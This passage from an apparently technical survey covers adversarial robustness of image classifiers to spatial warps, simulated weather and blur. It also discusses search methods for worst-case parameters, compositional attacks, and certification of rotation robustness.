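If a CIFAR-10-sized image has vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, and the pattern continues beyond the frame, shifting it one pixel to the right turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. All 3,072 values change by 1. The change has an L∞ size of 1, about 32 times the standard radius. Its L2 size is √3072, or about 55.4, which is 111 times the standard radius and the largest distance possible between two images of this size.

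A plain gray image is only half as far from the original as the shifted stripes are, at 27.7. Any Lp ball wide enough to contain the shifted stripes would therefore also contain an image with the stripes erased. On a photograph of a blank wall, the same one-pixel shift produces a pixel distance of zero. The distance depends on how much fine detail the image contains, so no single radius corresponds to "a shift of up to one pixel," and spatial attacks need limits on the movement itself.

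### Training on warps

The following networks trained on stAdv. Laidlaw and colleagues put a fixed bound on the displacements, which Xiao and colleagues had only penalized.

| Training images | Dataset | Clean accuracy, before → after | Accuracy under stAdv, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| stAdv (Laidlaw and Feizi) | CIFAR-10 | 92.2% → 82.7% | 0.9% → 26.2% |
| stAdv (Laidlaw and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 94.8% → 86.2% | 0.0% → 53.9% |
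| stAdv at twice the bound (Laidlaw and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 94.8% → 83.9% | 0.0% → 76.1% |
| stAdv (Laidlaw and colleagues) | ImageNet-100 | 89.1% → 77.1% | 0.0% → 65.3% |

As with recoloring, the larger network with the longer training run did far better. Doubling the training bound raised accuracy against the original attack by another 22 points, more than it had for recoloring, and lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points. But a wider training range does not always help. When Engstrom and colleagues widened worst-of-ten training to rotations of 40° and shifts of about 13%, accuracy under the original grid search rose from 69.2% to 71.2% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 52.8% to 50.2% on ImageNet.

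Elastic training also works against its own attack, though accuracy falls as the attack gets larger. On ImageNet-100, a normally trained network scores 86.7% on clean images. Among networks trained with Elastic at a range of bounds, the best accuracy under attack was 85.9% at ε = 0.25, 75.6% at ε = 4, 57.0% at ε = 8 and 22.5% at ε = 16. These figures somewhat overstate robustness, because the attack had to produce a particular wrong class, chosen at random, which is harder than producing any error.

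Training on warps lowers clean accuracy much more than training on rigid moves or recoloring does. In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, it lowered clean accuracy by 8.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 points on ImageNet-100, whereas recoloring barely affected it. One plausible reason is that a warp alters an object's shape, which a classifier needs, while a rotation preserves shape and a recoloring preserves outlines. The drop on ImageNet-100 was larger for warps even though they were less noticeable than the recoloring. At the bound used there, people called only 17% of the warped images different from their originals, less than half the share for recolored ones. The resulting robustness was also narrow, since the warp-trained networks had almost no robustness to ordinary pixel noise.

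### Camera pose and lens distortion

A rotated image resembles a photograph taken with the camera tilted sideways, and a shifted image resembles one with the subject off center. Smooth warps include mild lens distortion and natural variation in handwriting. Among the 15 common corruptions, the closest match is elastic transformation, which warps images at random.

The worst-case warp, however, does not have to resemble lens distortion. Simple lens distortion moves each point according to its distance from the image center, while the stAdv displacements are concentrated around the object and sometimes point in different directions along the same edge. These sets do not include other changes of camera pose. If a photographer walks around a car, its other side comes into view, and no displacement field can supply surfaces that the original photograph did not show. The sets also exclude fog,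 shadows and objects that block the view.

Rotating or shifting a digital image leaves empty areas at its borders. Engstrom and colleagues compared two ways of filling them, with black or with a mirror image of the nearby picture. Networks trained with one filling lost significant accuracy when tested with the other, although the allowed rotations and shifts were the same. Choosing the filling at random during training largely fixed this. Neither filling reproduces a real tilt, because a tilted camera captures more of the scene in the corners.

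## Worst-case fog, snow, rain and blur

Unlike warps, weather adds something between the camera and the scene. Graphics programs draw fog, snow and rain by feeding random numbers into a fixed procedure. Researchers can make the result adversarial by keeping the procedure and choosing the numbers with gradient steps, which requires every operation in the procedure to be differentiable. The same approach works for motion blur, which comes from movement during the exposure.

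### Fog and haze

Graphics programs often draw fog with the diamond-square algorithm, which fills a square grid with cloud-like values:

1. Give the four corners starting values.
2. Set the center to the average of the corners plus a random number.
3. Set the middle of each side to the average of the nearest points already filled in, plus another random number.
4. Repeat within each of the four smaller squares, drawing from a narrower range, until every point has a value.

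For example, corners of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 average 0.5, and a random number of 0.1 makes the center 0.6. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in the first version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, made these random numbers the parameters δ of an attack. Raising the 0.1 to 0.3 thickens the fog at the center and, through the averages, at the points around it. Numbers added early therefore affect large areas of fog, while those added later affect only fine detail. In the 2023 version, Kaufmann and colleagues run 80 gradient steps on ImageNet images and bound the L∞ norm of δ by 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

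Fog drawn this way ignores how far away things are. The standard physical equation for haze takes distance into account:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t).

Here J is the brightness a pixel would have in clear air, t is the share of its light that reaches the camera, and A is the brightness of the haze. With J = 0.2, t = 0.6 and A = 0.9, the pixel becomes 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.48. A brighter pixel at the same distance, with J = 0.8, becomes 0.84. The difference between the two shrinks from 0.6 to 0.36 because haze multiplies contrast by t. The value of t falls with distance as t = exp(−βd), where d is the scene depth at that pixel and β is the haze density.

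*AdvHaze* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2021) attacks by changing A and β, and uses a neural network to estimate depth from the single photograph. Its simpler attack uses one value of each for the whole image. It starts from A = 0.9 and β = 0.1 and takes ten steps of 0.01, so the haze can range from none to twice the starting density. At the thickest haze, with A = 1.0 and β = 0.2, t falls from 0.6 to 0.36 and the dark pixel above becomes 0.71. Yet this attack fooled four ImageNet classifiers on only 3% to 9% of images.

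Their stronger attack lets A and β vary from pixel to pixel, smooths both with a Gaussian filter, and limits how far they can move from their starting values. It keeps A equal across the three color channels so that the haze stays gray. It succeeded on 96% to nearly 100% of images. The vignetting attack described earlier showed the same pattern. Haze drifts in uneven patches, so some variation is realistic. But Gao and colleagues did not test randomly uneven haze, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from the unevenness and how much from the search.

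### Snow and rain

The 2019 snow attack by Kang and colleagues places flakes at random spots and adjusts their brightness and direction. The 2023 redesign by Kaufmann and colleagues starts from an array that is almost entirely zeros. A filter spreads each nonzero entry into a small flake. For example, a filter with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 along a diagonal turns an entry of 0.8 into a streak with brightnesses 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16. The search changes only the nonzero entries, so the flakes stay where they are and grow brighter or fainter. On ImageNet images, the attack limits the L2 norm of the entries to 10, 15 or 25.

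People can still see what is in the picture. Human raters choosing from a list of labels were right on 90.0% of the snowy images and 95.4% of the clean ones.

Zhai, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception*, draw rain by imitating a camera's exposure. They scatter bright dots over a black image, shift the dots a little at a time in one direction, and add up the shifted copies with a weight for each. The dots become streaks, which they add to the photograph. Gradient steps adjust three groups of numbers:

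- **The dots** set how heavy the rain is. At most 0.5% of pixels may hold one, which is about 447 dots in an image of 299 by 299 pixels.
- **The shift** sets the direction and length of the streaks, with a limit of 0.2 on its parameters.
- **The weights** set how bright and smooth each streak is, with a limit of 0.3 on each.

This rain fooled Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, on 98.6% of 1,000 images. A similar attack reduced an object detector's average precision on KITTI, a driving dataset, from 74.6% to 5.6%. Thirty people rated the rain about as realistic as rain from a physics-based renderer. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike the renderer, their method ignores the light in the scene.

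### Motion blur

When an object moves while the shutter is open, the photograph blends its successive positions. *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses this motion blur as an attack. A separate network picks out the main object, then the attack shifts the object and the background in small steps, each along its own straight path, and averages the shifted copies.

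The search adjusts the paths and the weights in the average. No path may exceed 0.4 of the image size horizontally or vertically, and at most 15 copies may have nonzero weight. The weights must add up to 1, and the original position must have the largest weight. All pixels of the object share one set of weights, as do all pixels of the background.

The weights strongly affect the blurred pixel value. Suppose five copies place the values 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 at one pixel. Equal weights, which correspond to motion at constant speed, give 0.62. Weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which correspond to an object that lingers at the start and then moves off quickly, give 0.41.

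Guo and colleagues' motion-blur attack fooled Inception v3 on 65.6% of images, compared with 34.7% for ordinary Gaussian blur and 30.0% for out-of-focus blur of similar size. When they gave every pixel its own weights, the success rate rose to 89.2%, but the result looked like noise rather than motion.

Kaufmann and colleagues' 2023 collection includes a simpler blur, which mixes each pixel with its value in a blurred copy of the image. The attack adjusts the mixing proportions and smooths them so that neighboring pixels get similar amounts of blur. It leaves out the direction of motion.

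### Weather in three dimensions

In video, weather also has to move plausibly from one frame to the next. *Distracting Downpour* (Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, 2023) attacks networks that estimate optical flow, which is how far and in which direction each pixel moves between two frames. It adds 3D particles to the scene that fall from the first frame to the second, disappear behind objects, and look smaller with distance. Snow consists of 3,000 small white particles, rain of blurred streaks, and fog of 60 large translucent clouds.

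Occlusion is an obstacle for gradients, because a flake is either in front of a wall or behind it. Schmalfuss and colleagues replace this switch with a smooth one,

V = 1 / (1 + exp(β(d − D))),

where V is the flake's visibility, d its depth, D the depth of the scene behind that pixel, and β in this formula the sharpness of the switch. With β = 30, a flake 0.05 units in front of a wall is about 82% visible, and moving it slightly changes that figure, so the search receives a usable gradient.

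The search adjusts each particle's position before and after its fall, its color and its transparency, a total of at least 24,000 numbers for 3,000 particles. A penalty keeps the particles near their starting positions, and a change of variables keeps colors and transparencies within valid ranges. The search is meant to make the network predict no motion at all.

Optimized snow changed the estimated motion in frames from *Sintel*, an animated film, by an average of 7 to 21 pixels, depending on the network. The estimates of FlowFormer, an accurate recent network, changed least. Those of less accurate networks that resist small pixel noise well changed most. Schmalfuss and colleagues explain that the accurate networks detect single flakes as small moving objects, while the others spread the flakes' motion over large areas.

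### Random versus optimized weather

The table compares each optimized effect with an ordinary version of it.

| Effect and network | Measure | Ordinary version | Optimized version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, ResNet-50 (Kaufmann and colleagues) | Images misclassified | 25.2% | 96.9% |
| Rain, Inception v3 (Zhai and colleagues) | Images misclassified | 45.5% | 98.6% |
| Motion blur, Inception v3 (Guo and colleagues) | Images misclassified | 36.4% | 65.3% |
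| Gray falling particles, RAFT (Schmalfuss and colleagues) | Average change in estimated motion | 3.80 pixels | 8.32 pixels |

The snow comparison is the cleanest, because both versions come from the same program and only the search differs. Random snow barely raised ResNet-50's error rate, which was already 24.8% on clean images. Guo and colleagues chose the direction and length of the "ordinary" blur to cause errors and only held the weights equal, so that blur is not truly random. Zhai and colleagues took their ordinary rain streaks from another rendering method and matched the area covered but not the brightness, so part of the gap between ordinary and worst-case rain may come from how the streaks were drawn.

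In the 2019 experiments, Kang and colleagues found that optimizing the snow made the flakes fainter, but they misled the classifier more than heavy random snow did. The paper illustrates this with example images.

Light snow can do more harm than heavy snow. Suppose four flakes change the score of a wrong class by +0.3, −0.3, +0.1 and −0.1 per unit of brightness. At a brightness of 0.8 each, their effects cancel. If the search removes the two flakes with negative effects and dims the others to 0.4, the total brightness falls from 3.2 to 0.8, but the wrong class's score rises by 0.16. The effects of heavy random snow mostly cancel in this way, so a limit on the amount of snow is a poor guide to how much harm it can do.

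Much of the extra harm is specific to the network under attack. Kaufmann and colleagues optimized snow against ResNet-50 and tested ConvNeXt-V2-tiny, a newer network, on the resulting images. Its accuracy was 65.2%, compared with 81.4% under random snow and 0.6% under snow optimized against it directly. Zhai and colleagues' optimized rain was 53 points more effective than ordinary rain against Inception v3, but only 8 to 19 points more effective against three other networks. A real storm is not tuned to any network, so its effect should be closer to that of the random versions. A harmful pattern could still occur by chance, since a car encounters many patterns over thousands of hours of driving.

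Networks can rank differently on the unoptimized and optimized versions of the same attacks. Averaged over eight attacks, including snow, a ResNet-50 trained on L2 noise was less accurate than a normally trained one on the unoptimized versions (43.2% against 55.2%) but more accurate on the optimized versions (13.9% against 1.6%).

### Training and testing on the same attack

Kang and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks on their fog and snow attacks, using ImageNet-100. They report the best accuracy any of these networks reached at each of six attack sizes.

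| Attack | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 | Size 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 85.8% | 83.8% | 79.0% | 68.4% | 67.9% | 64.7% |
| Snow | 84.0% | 81.1% | 77.7% | 65.6% | 59.5% | 41.2% |

A normally trained network scored 86.7% on clean images, and a weather-trained network scored only a few points lower under small amounts of worst-case fog or snow. Weather training helps a lot, since the benchmark scores in the same paper imply that a ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet training averages only about 12% under the fog attack and 8% under the snow attack over these sizes. As with the Elastic results, the attack had to produce a particular wrong class, so all of these accuracies are somewhat higher than they would be if any wrong class counted. They measure resistance to fog and snow chosen by an attacker, and are little guide to accuracy in ordinary bad weather.

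### Training on rendered effects and testing on random ones

Guo and colleagues tested whether training on adversarial blur helps a classifier handle blur that wasn't optimized to fool it. They added 0.2 million adversarially blurred images to 1.1 million ImageNet training images and trained an Inception-ResNet v2 classifier. Its error on the motion-blur images of ImageNet-C fell from 73.0% to 53.2%.

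This is a large gain, but the experiment lacks a comparison with training on 0.2 million randomly blurred images. Any motion blur in training would probably have helped on a motion-blur test, so the result does not show that the worst-case search contributed. The procedure also appears to have used a fixed set of blurred images, whereas full adversarial training would search for new ones as the weights changed.

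A second experiment in the same paper suggests the opposite. Guo and colleagues placed DeblurGANv2, a network that sharpens blurred photographs, in front of the Inception v3 classifier. They then retrained DeblurGANv2 on adversarial blur and measured how often each kind of blur still fooled the classifier.

| Blur | No sharpening | Original DeblurGANv2 | Retrained on adversarial blur |
|---|---|---|---|
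| Adversarial weights | 65.3% | 31.4% | 22.9% |
| Equal weights | 36.4% | 15.2% | 26.4% |

Retraining made the sharpener better on adversarial blur but considerably worse on the equal-weight blur it had handled well before. Two other classifiers showed the same pattern. Adversarial blur concentrates on unusual weightings, and a network that trains on them can evidently get worse at the ordinary case. Mixing both kinds of blur in training might avoid this.

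Zhai and colleagues also trained a preprocessing network, one that removes rain. They blended several layers of adversarial rain at random and added the blend to the training images. Ordinary rain reduced Inception v3's accuracy from 95.9% to 54.5%. The rain remover PreNet restored it to 82.4%, and the version trained with adversarial rain restored it to 85.6%. Three other classifiers gained 2.5 to 3.1 points. The accuracies before rain removal match those under the denser ordinary rain in the earlier attack experiment, so the test images evidently contain unoptimized synthetic rain.

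On Rain100H, a standard set of synthetic rainy images, adding adversarial rain to the training raised PreNet's restoration quality by 1.2 decibels. AugMix, a general method that mixes simple image edits, achieved more than half that gain without adversarial rain. On Rain1400, another synthetic set, adversarial rain raised quality by 0.4 decibels, while AugMix slightly lowered it.

Schmalfuss and colleagues did the reverse, training the optical-flow network RAFT on frames with random snow and then testing it on both random and optimized weather. The entries are average changes in estimated motion, in pixels, so lower is better.

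| Training frames with snow | Random snow | Random rain | Random fog | Optimized snow | Optimized rain | Optimized fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.19 | 3.60 | 3.54 | 9.93 | 8.02 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 1.66 | 3.52 | 3.76 | 5.96 | 0.93 |
| 100% | 0.83 | 1.37 | 3.57 | 3.48 | 5.61 | 1.04 |

The random and optimized columns use different frames, so numbers can be compared only within a column. Training with random snow in half of the frames cut the effect of new random snow by 78% and that of optimized snow by 62%. The network also improved on rain, which was held out of training, probably because this program draws snow and rain with similar small particles. It did not improve on fog, which consists of a few large clouds. The optimized tests used frames from the film's training set, which RAFT also trains on, so the gains on those tests may be somewhat overstated.

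Training RAFT with snow in half the frames also slightly lowered its error on unaltered frames in all three tests that Schmalfuss and colleagues ran, while snow in every frame raised it in two of them. They point out that random snow adds almost no computation to training, whereas optimizing snow for the film's test frames can take several days on one graphics processor. They did not train on optimized snow, so the experiment shows that training on random snow can help a lot, but not whether optimized snow would help more.

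### Real weather and real cameras

Tests on rendered images do not establish how a network will perform in an actual storm. ImageNet-C's motion blur is generated by a program, and Schmalfuss and colleagues measured resistance to weather on frames from an animated film. One of their tests on unaltered frames used real photographs from KITTI, and training with snow in half of the frames lowered the share of badly estimated pixels from 5.65% to 5.54%. But the KITTI photographs were mostly taken in bright conditions, so this result does not measure performance in real snow. Kang and colleagues tested their fog- and snow-trained networks only against attacks.

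Researchers have recreated some of the attacks physically. Zhai and colleagues sprinkled water from a can and used an electric fan to imitate the wind direction their search had found, and the resulting photograph fooled an object detector. Guo and colleagues took a long-exposure photograph of a cup while moving the phone along a computed path, and the blurred image fooled Inception v3. Both groups showed only a few examples.

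Guo and colleagues ran a larger test in AirSim, a driving and flight simulator, where they moved a virtual camera precisely past 70 parked cars. Blur from the camera's movement fooled Inception v3 in 85.3% of cases. The same pictures fooled three other classifiers only 10% to 15% of the time, although the digitally optimized blur had fooled those classifiers more than 80% of the time. Real motion cannot reproduce the digital blur's finely tuned weights, and without them the attack lost much of its effect on other networks.

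These physical tests all concern attacks on undefended networks. Testing the defense would require photographing the same scenes in clear and bad weather and comparing a network trained on optimized weather with one trained on an equal amount of random weather. The outcome would also depend on what the renderers leave out. Real rain makes roads shine, and real snow settles on signs and lane markings, while the attacks here only draw particles, streaks or a veil over a clear-weather photograph. Shining roads and settled snow are hard to write as a formula, which is one reason to learn weather from collections of images.

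## Searching for the worst parameters

Every attack in the last three sections needs a search for harmful parameters, such as an angle, the brightness of some snowflakes or a field of displacements. Researchers have searched with grids, random draws and gradient steps, with widely varying success. In a defense, the search determines which images the network trains on and, later, how robust the trained network appears.

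### What makes the search hard

Gradient steps on the parameters δ climb toward a nearby peak of the loss, which may be far from the highest one. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against rotation angle and sideways shift, and found many local peaks, often low ones. A network may also misclassify an image at one angle, classify it correctly at a slightly larger angle, and misclassify it again beyond that. For handwritten digits, they found fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient gives almost no direction.

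The transformation itself can also make the search harder. Some parameters are discrete, such as the pixel where a snowflake sits, so the search cannot adjust them in small steps. JPEG compression rounds numbers, and a rounded number usually stays the same when its input changes slightly, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

When an attack combines several transformations, their order matters too. For a pixel with value 0.4, adding 0.2 for brightness and then multiplying by 1.3 for contrast gives 0.78, while the opposite order gives 0.72. The difference of 0.06 is almost twice the standard L∞ radius of 8/255.

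### Grids and random draws

A grid search needs no gradients and cannot get stuck at a poor local maximum, but it tries every combination of values, so the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With ten values per parameter, three parameters require 1,000 evaluations and eight require 100 million. At 1,000 evaluations per second, the search would take one second per image for three parameters and about 28 hours for eight.

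A grid can also miss a harmful setting between its points. This seems to be a minor problem for rotations and shifts, since Yang and colleagues found that a finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly. But even a three-parameter grid is too slow for training, because it would multiply the running time by roughly the number of grid points.

Worst-of-k search instead draws k settings at random and keeps the one with the highest loss. The probability that at least one draw lands in the worst fraction p of the set is

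1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Ten random draws have a 65% chance of including a point from the worst 10% of the set, but only a 9.6% chance of including one from the worst 1%. Raising the latter chance to 95% takes 299 draws. These figures do not depend on the number of parameters.

Worst-of-ten training is slow because it needs ten forward passes through the network to choose an image and one backward pass to learn from it, whereas ordinary training needs one of each. *AutoJoin* (2022) makes the same criticism of MaxUp, which also trains on the most harmful of several altered copies, because the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of extra passes.

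### Gradient steps on the parameters

PGD can search over the parameters δ instead of the pixels whenever the transformation is differentiable. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, however many parameters there are. Rendering adds some time, but Kaufmann and colleagues found that most of their attacks run about as fast as PGD on pixels.

Engstrom and colleagues compared the methods on rotations and shifts. The table shows the accuracy of normally trained networks, so a lower number means a better search.

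| Search | Settings tried per image | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 0 | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random draw | 1 | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| PGD | 200 | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten | 10 | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid | 775 | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Two hundred gradient steps did about as well as a single random draw, and far worse than ten random draws.

Kaufmann and colleagues got the opposite result on their eight main attacks, which include Elastic, Snow and an attack on JPEG coefficients. A randomized grid search with 1,000 forward passes per image left average accuracy at 74.1%, while gradient search lowered it to 7.2%.

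### Why the two comparisons disagree

The number of parameters explains much of the difference. Rotation and shifting together have three, while elastic deformation has two for each pixel, or 100,352 for a 224 by 224 image.

Suppose the loss is the average of d parameters, each between −1 and 1. Its maximum is 1, and a gradient search finds it easily because the loss rises with every parameter. With three parameters, the highest loss among 1,000 random draws is typically about 0.89. With 1,000 parameters, it is typically only 0.06, because the parameters in each draw average out. That draw is still in the worst 1% of the set by volume, but almost all of that 1% has a loss far below the maximum. The formula for worst-of-k search is therefore reassuring only when the set has few parameters.

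This example has no false peaks, so it doesn't show the effect of smoothness. Rotation moves all the pixels, and the loss can rise and fall several times over 60 degrees. With only three parameters, the search has few directions in which to escape a low peak. In an attack with thousands of parameters, each one usually changes the image only slightly. When the search can no longer improve one parameter, it can often still improve another.

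How well PGD works also depends on the network. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ noise, PGD over rotations and shifts lowered accuracy to 33.2%, compared with 58.3% for one random draw. Training against pixel noise may have smoothed the loss enough for gradients to help. Worst-of-ten search still lowered accuracy further, to 19.4%, and grid search lowered it to 6.0%.

In the color-curve attack described earlier, gradient search grew stronger and random search weaker as the curve gained more pieces. The same choice between random draws and gradient steps arises with learned models of weather, which a later section covers.

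### Renderers without useful gradients

If part of a renderer has no useful gradient, a researcher can replace that part with a smooth approximation. For rounding, one such stand-in is

r(x) = round(x) + (x − round(x))³.

At x = 2.4, ordinary rounding gives 2 and has a slope of zero. The stand-in gives 2.064 and has a slope of 0.48, which gives the search a direction to move in. Kang and colleagues used a similar approach to make JPEG compression differentiable, and the smooth visibility switch for falling snow in the previous section serves the same purpose. The final parameters should go back through the original renderer, because an image that causes an error only when rendered with the approximation is not in the perturbation set.

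Another solution is to draw the discrete parameters at random and optimize only the rest, as the snow attack does. Kaufmann and colleagues' Kaleidoscope attack randomly scatters polygons over the image, then adjusts the color inside them and the brightness of their borders. This keeps the search fast, but the layout of flakes or polygons stays fixed, so finding a more harmful one requires repeating the search from new random layouts.

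*Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) uses no gradients of the transformation. It trains networks that take a photograph of the road and return a steering angle. It uses nine basic image changes: blur, noise, lens distortion, and shifts in red, green, blue, hue, saturation and value.

They first choose a few strengths for each change. Strengths of blur and hue have no common unit, so they measure both by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a network's features on two collections of images. They place the levels close together where steering accuracy changes quickly with FID and far apart elsewhere. Each training round then runs as follows:

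1. Test the current network on a copy of the dataset for every level of every change.
2. For each of the nine changes, pick the level with the lowest accuracy.
3. Train on the nine chosen copies together with the original images.

A final stage trains on the original images alone, and stops if overall accuracy on clean and altered images starts to fall.

With five levels per change, a round would test 45 datasets, while a full grid over all nine changes would have almost two million combinations. However, the method does not search for harmful combinations, and it picks one level for the whole dataset instead of one for each image. If half the images fail only when darkened and the other half only when lightened, accuracy is 50% at either level, even though the network fails on every image at one of them.

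Shen and colleagues nevertheless report best-case improvements of 87% on combined changes and 77% on changes left out of training, such as simulated snow, fog and frost.

### Turning the bound into a penalty

For a condition that clipping cannot enforce, the recoloring and warping attacks described earlier use a penalty λP(δ), where P measures how badly δ violates the condition. The weight λ is hard to choose. Suppose the attack gains aδ from changing a single parameter by δ, and the penalty is λδ². The gain minus the penalty is largest at δ = a/(2λ). With λ = 2, an image with a = 2 gets δ = 0.5, and an image with a = 6 gets δ = 1.5. If the intended limit is 0.5, the second image's δ is outside the perturbation set. Raising λ to 6 reduces that δ to 0.5, but it also reduces the first image's δ to 0.17, which makes the attack on that image needlessly weak.

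Lagrangian methods solve this by adjusting λ for each image, raising it when the result exceeds the limit and lowering it when the result falls below. Trying five values of λ with 40 gradient steps each takes 200 steps, five times as many as one run. A limit on LPIPS distance also requires such methods, since no simple formula returns an image to the allowed set. Kaufmann and colleagues chose attacks with fixed limits on δ partly so that the perturbation set would not depend on how well such a search worked.

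### Several transformations in a row

A real photograph can be tilted, dark and faded at once. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, train on chains of up to six changes, with these limits:

- **Hue:** any shift around the color wheel
- **Saturation and contrast:** multiplication by 0.7 to 1.3
- **Brightness:** a shift of up to 0.2 either way
- **Rotation:** up to 10° either way
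- **L∞ noise:** 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet

For a given order of changes, their attack optimizes one change at a time. It might run ten gradient steps on the hue shift, apply the result, run ten steps on the rotation of the recolored image, and so on. This takes far fewer evaluations than a grid search. For the five changes other than noise, ten steps per change from each of five starting points come to 250 steps, while a grid with ten values per parameter has 100,000 points. The gradient attack was also stronger than the grid search in their comparison.

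Hsiung and colleagues also tried adjusting all the parameters together. This worked less well than adjusting them one at a time, even though a joint search should in principle find better combinations. The joint search fooled an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network on 72.0% of the images that the network had classified correctly. Judging by their accuracy figures, the one-at-a-time search did so on about 96%. They suggest that the joint problem is harder to optimize because it has more variables.

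Six changes can follow one another in 720 orders, and an order has no gradient. The attack therefore uses a table Z of weights, in which each row stands for a position in the chain and each column for a change:

1. Build a blended image. At each position, apply every change separately and average the results with the weights in that row.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and raise the weights that increase the loss.
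3. Rescale the table until every row and every column adds up to 1.
4. Turn the table into an actual order by giving each position one change.

The attack then optimizes the parameters in the new order and may revise the order up to five times. Learning the order lowered the accuracy of the L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network from 10.8% under random orders to 3.7%.

On ImageNet, adjusting contrast and then adding noise fooled an L∞-trained network on 58.2% of images, compared with 48.8% when the noise came first. When the noise comes last, the search can fit it exactly to the final image, while a later change of contrast may disturb noise the search has already tuned.

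Hsiung and colleagues start from a network that already resists L∞ noise, because training from scratch was unstable. They run seven gradient steps on each change. The table gives results for ResNet-50 networks under attacks whose order is learned.

| Training | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Five changes, no noise | All six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
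| L∞ noise | CIFAR-10 | 87.0% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| Chains in random order | CIFAR-10 | 82.3% | 66.0% | 18.8% |
| Chains in learned order | CIFAR-10 | 82.1% | 66.6% | 21.8% |
| Ordinary | ImageNet | 76.1% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| L∞ noise | ImageNet | 62.4% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| Chains in random order | ImageNet | 60.0% | 38.9% | 11.8% |

Chain training helps a great deal against the five changes without noise, where L∞ training does worse than no defense. Accuracy against all six together remains low. Chain training also resists noise somewhat less well than L∞ training. On ImageNet, a saturation change followed by noise fooled the chain-trained network on 59.6% of images and the L∞-trained one on 52.4%.

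Learning the order during training added only three points against the full attack on CIFAR-10 and raised the training time from 16 to 28 hours on eight graphics processors. For this reason, Hsiung and colleagues used random orders on ImageNet, where training still took about three days on 64 processors.

Searching for the parameters seems to matter more than searching for the order. Hsiung and colleagues altered the CIFAR-10 images once with random parameters and orders, then ran ordinary adversarial training on the altered images. With a larger network, this gave 47.5% accuracy against the five-change attack, compared with 67.8% for chain training with random orders. Part of the gap may come from using a fixed set of altered images, since chain training produces new ones throughout.

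### How a weak search inflates robustness

Suppose every test image has a harmful region that fills 1% of the perturbation set. Worst-of-ten search misses that region on 90.4% of images, so the measured accuracy would be 90.4%, although the true worst-case accuracy is zero. In a real example, Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 62.7% under PGD and 2.8% under the grid.

The error does more harm because it affects some networks more than others. Kaufmann and colleagues found this when they reran a test of L∞ noise with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of gradient attacks. The table compares a ResNet-50 trained against L∞ noise with DINOv2 ViT-large, a large pretrained vision model without such training.

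| Network | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞-trained ResNet-50 | 46.8% | 38.9% | 23.9% | 33.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 16.7% | 15.3% | 14.4% | 0.0% |

The stronger attack lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by five points and DINOv2's to zero. The PGD results had already suggested that the search was failing on DINOv2, because quadrupling the noise barely lowered its accuracy. Even a network that resists small noise normally loses much more accuracy as the noise grows. DINOv2 also has the highest average among the leading models on Kaufmann and colleagues' eight other attacks, at 27.7%, but those attacks use PGD too, so that score may also be inflated.

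Repeated runs of PGD can agree even when they all miss the same harmful settings. When Kaufmann and colleagues repeated their eight attacks from different random starting points, the average accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks varied by only about 0.1 points, so one run is enough to estimate what PGD finds. Comparing different kinds of search is more informative. If a few random draws find more harmful settings than hundreds of gradient steps, as they did for rotations, the gradient result is a poor measure of robustness.

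Testing only a narrow range of attack sizes can be similarly misleading. Kang and colleagues found that an L2-trained network seemed to resist small Elastic warps but failed against large ones.

### Proofs over a whole range of parameters

A stronger search can lower the measured accuracy, but it cannot prove that no harmful setting remains. A certificate is a proof of this for every value in a continuous range. Testing a grid of angles does not provide one, because the network might still fail at angles between the grid points.

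Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, enclose all the rotated versions of an image between simple bounds. For each pixel, their method, called DeepG, finds one straight line below its possible values and one above:

1. Compute the pixel's value at some random angles, and fit a line below those values.
2. Find a limit on how far the line could rise above the true value at any untested angle, using a bound on how fast the value can change.
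3. Lower the line by that amount. Find the upper line in the same way.

In one example, a pixel of a handwritten digit has the value 0.98 at an angle of 0.1 radians and 0.44 at 0.7 radians. The line fitted as a lower bound is 1.07 − 0.9φ, where φ is the angle. This line might exceed the pixel's true value by up to 0.10, including a small tolerance, so it is lowered by that amount to 0.97 − 0.9φ. A verification program then takes the bounds for all pixels and tries to prove that the network correctly labels every image within them.

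For rotations of up to 10° on CIFAR-10, DeepG certified 87.8% of the images that a small network classified correctly. An earlier method, which gave each pixel a fixed minimum and maximum, certified 28.4%. Random rotations made the network misclassify 10.8% of these images, so DeepG left 1.4% undecided.

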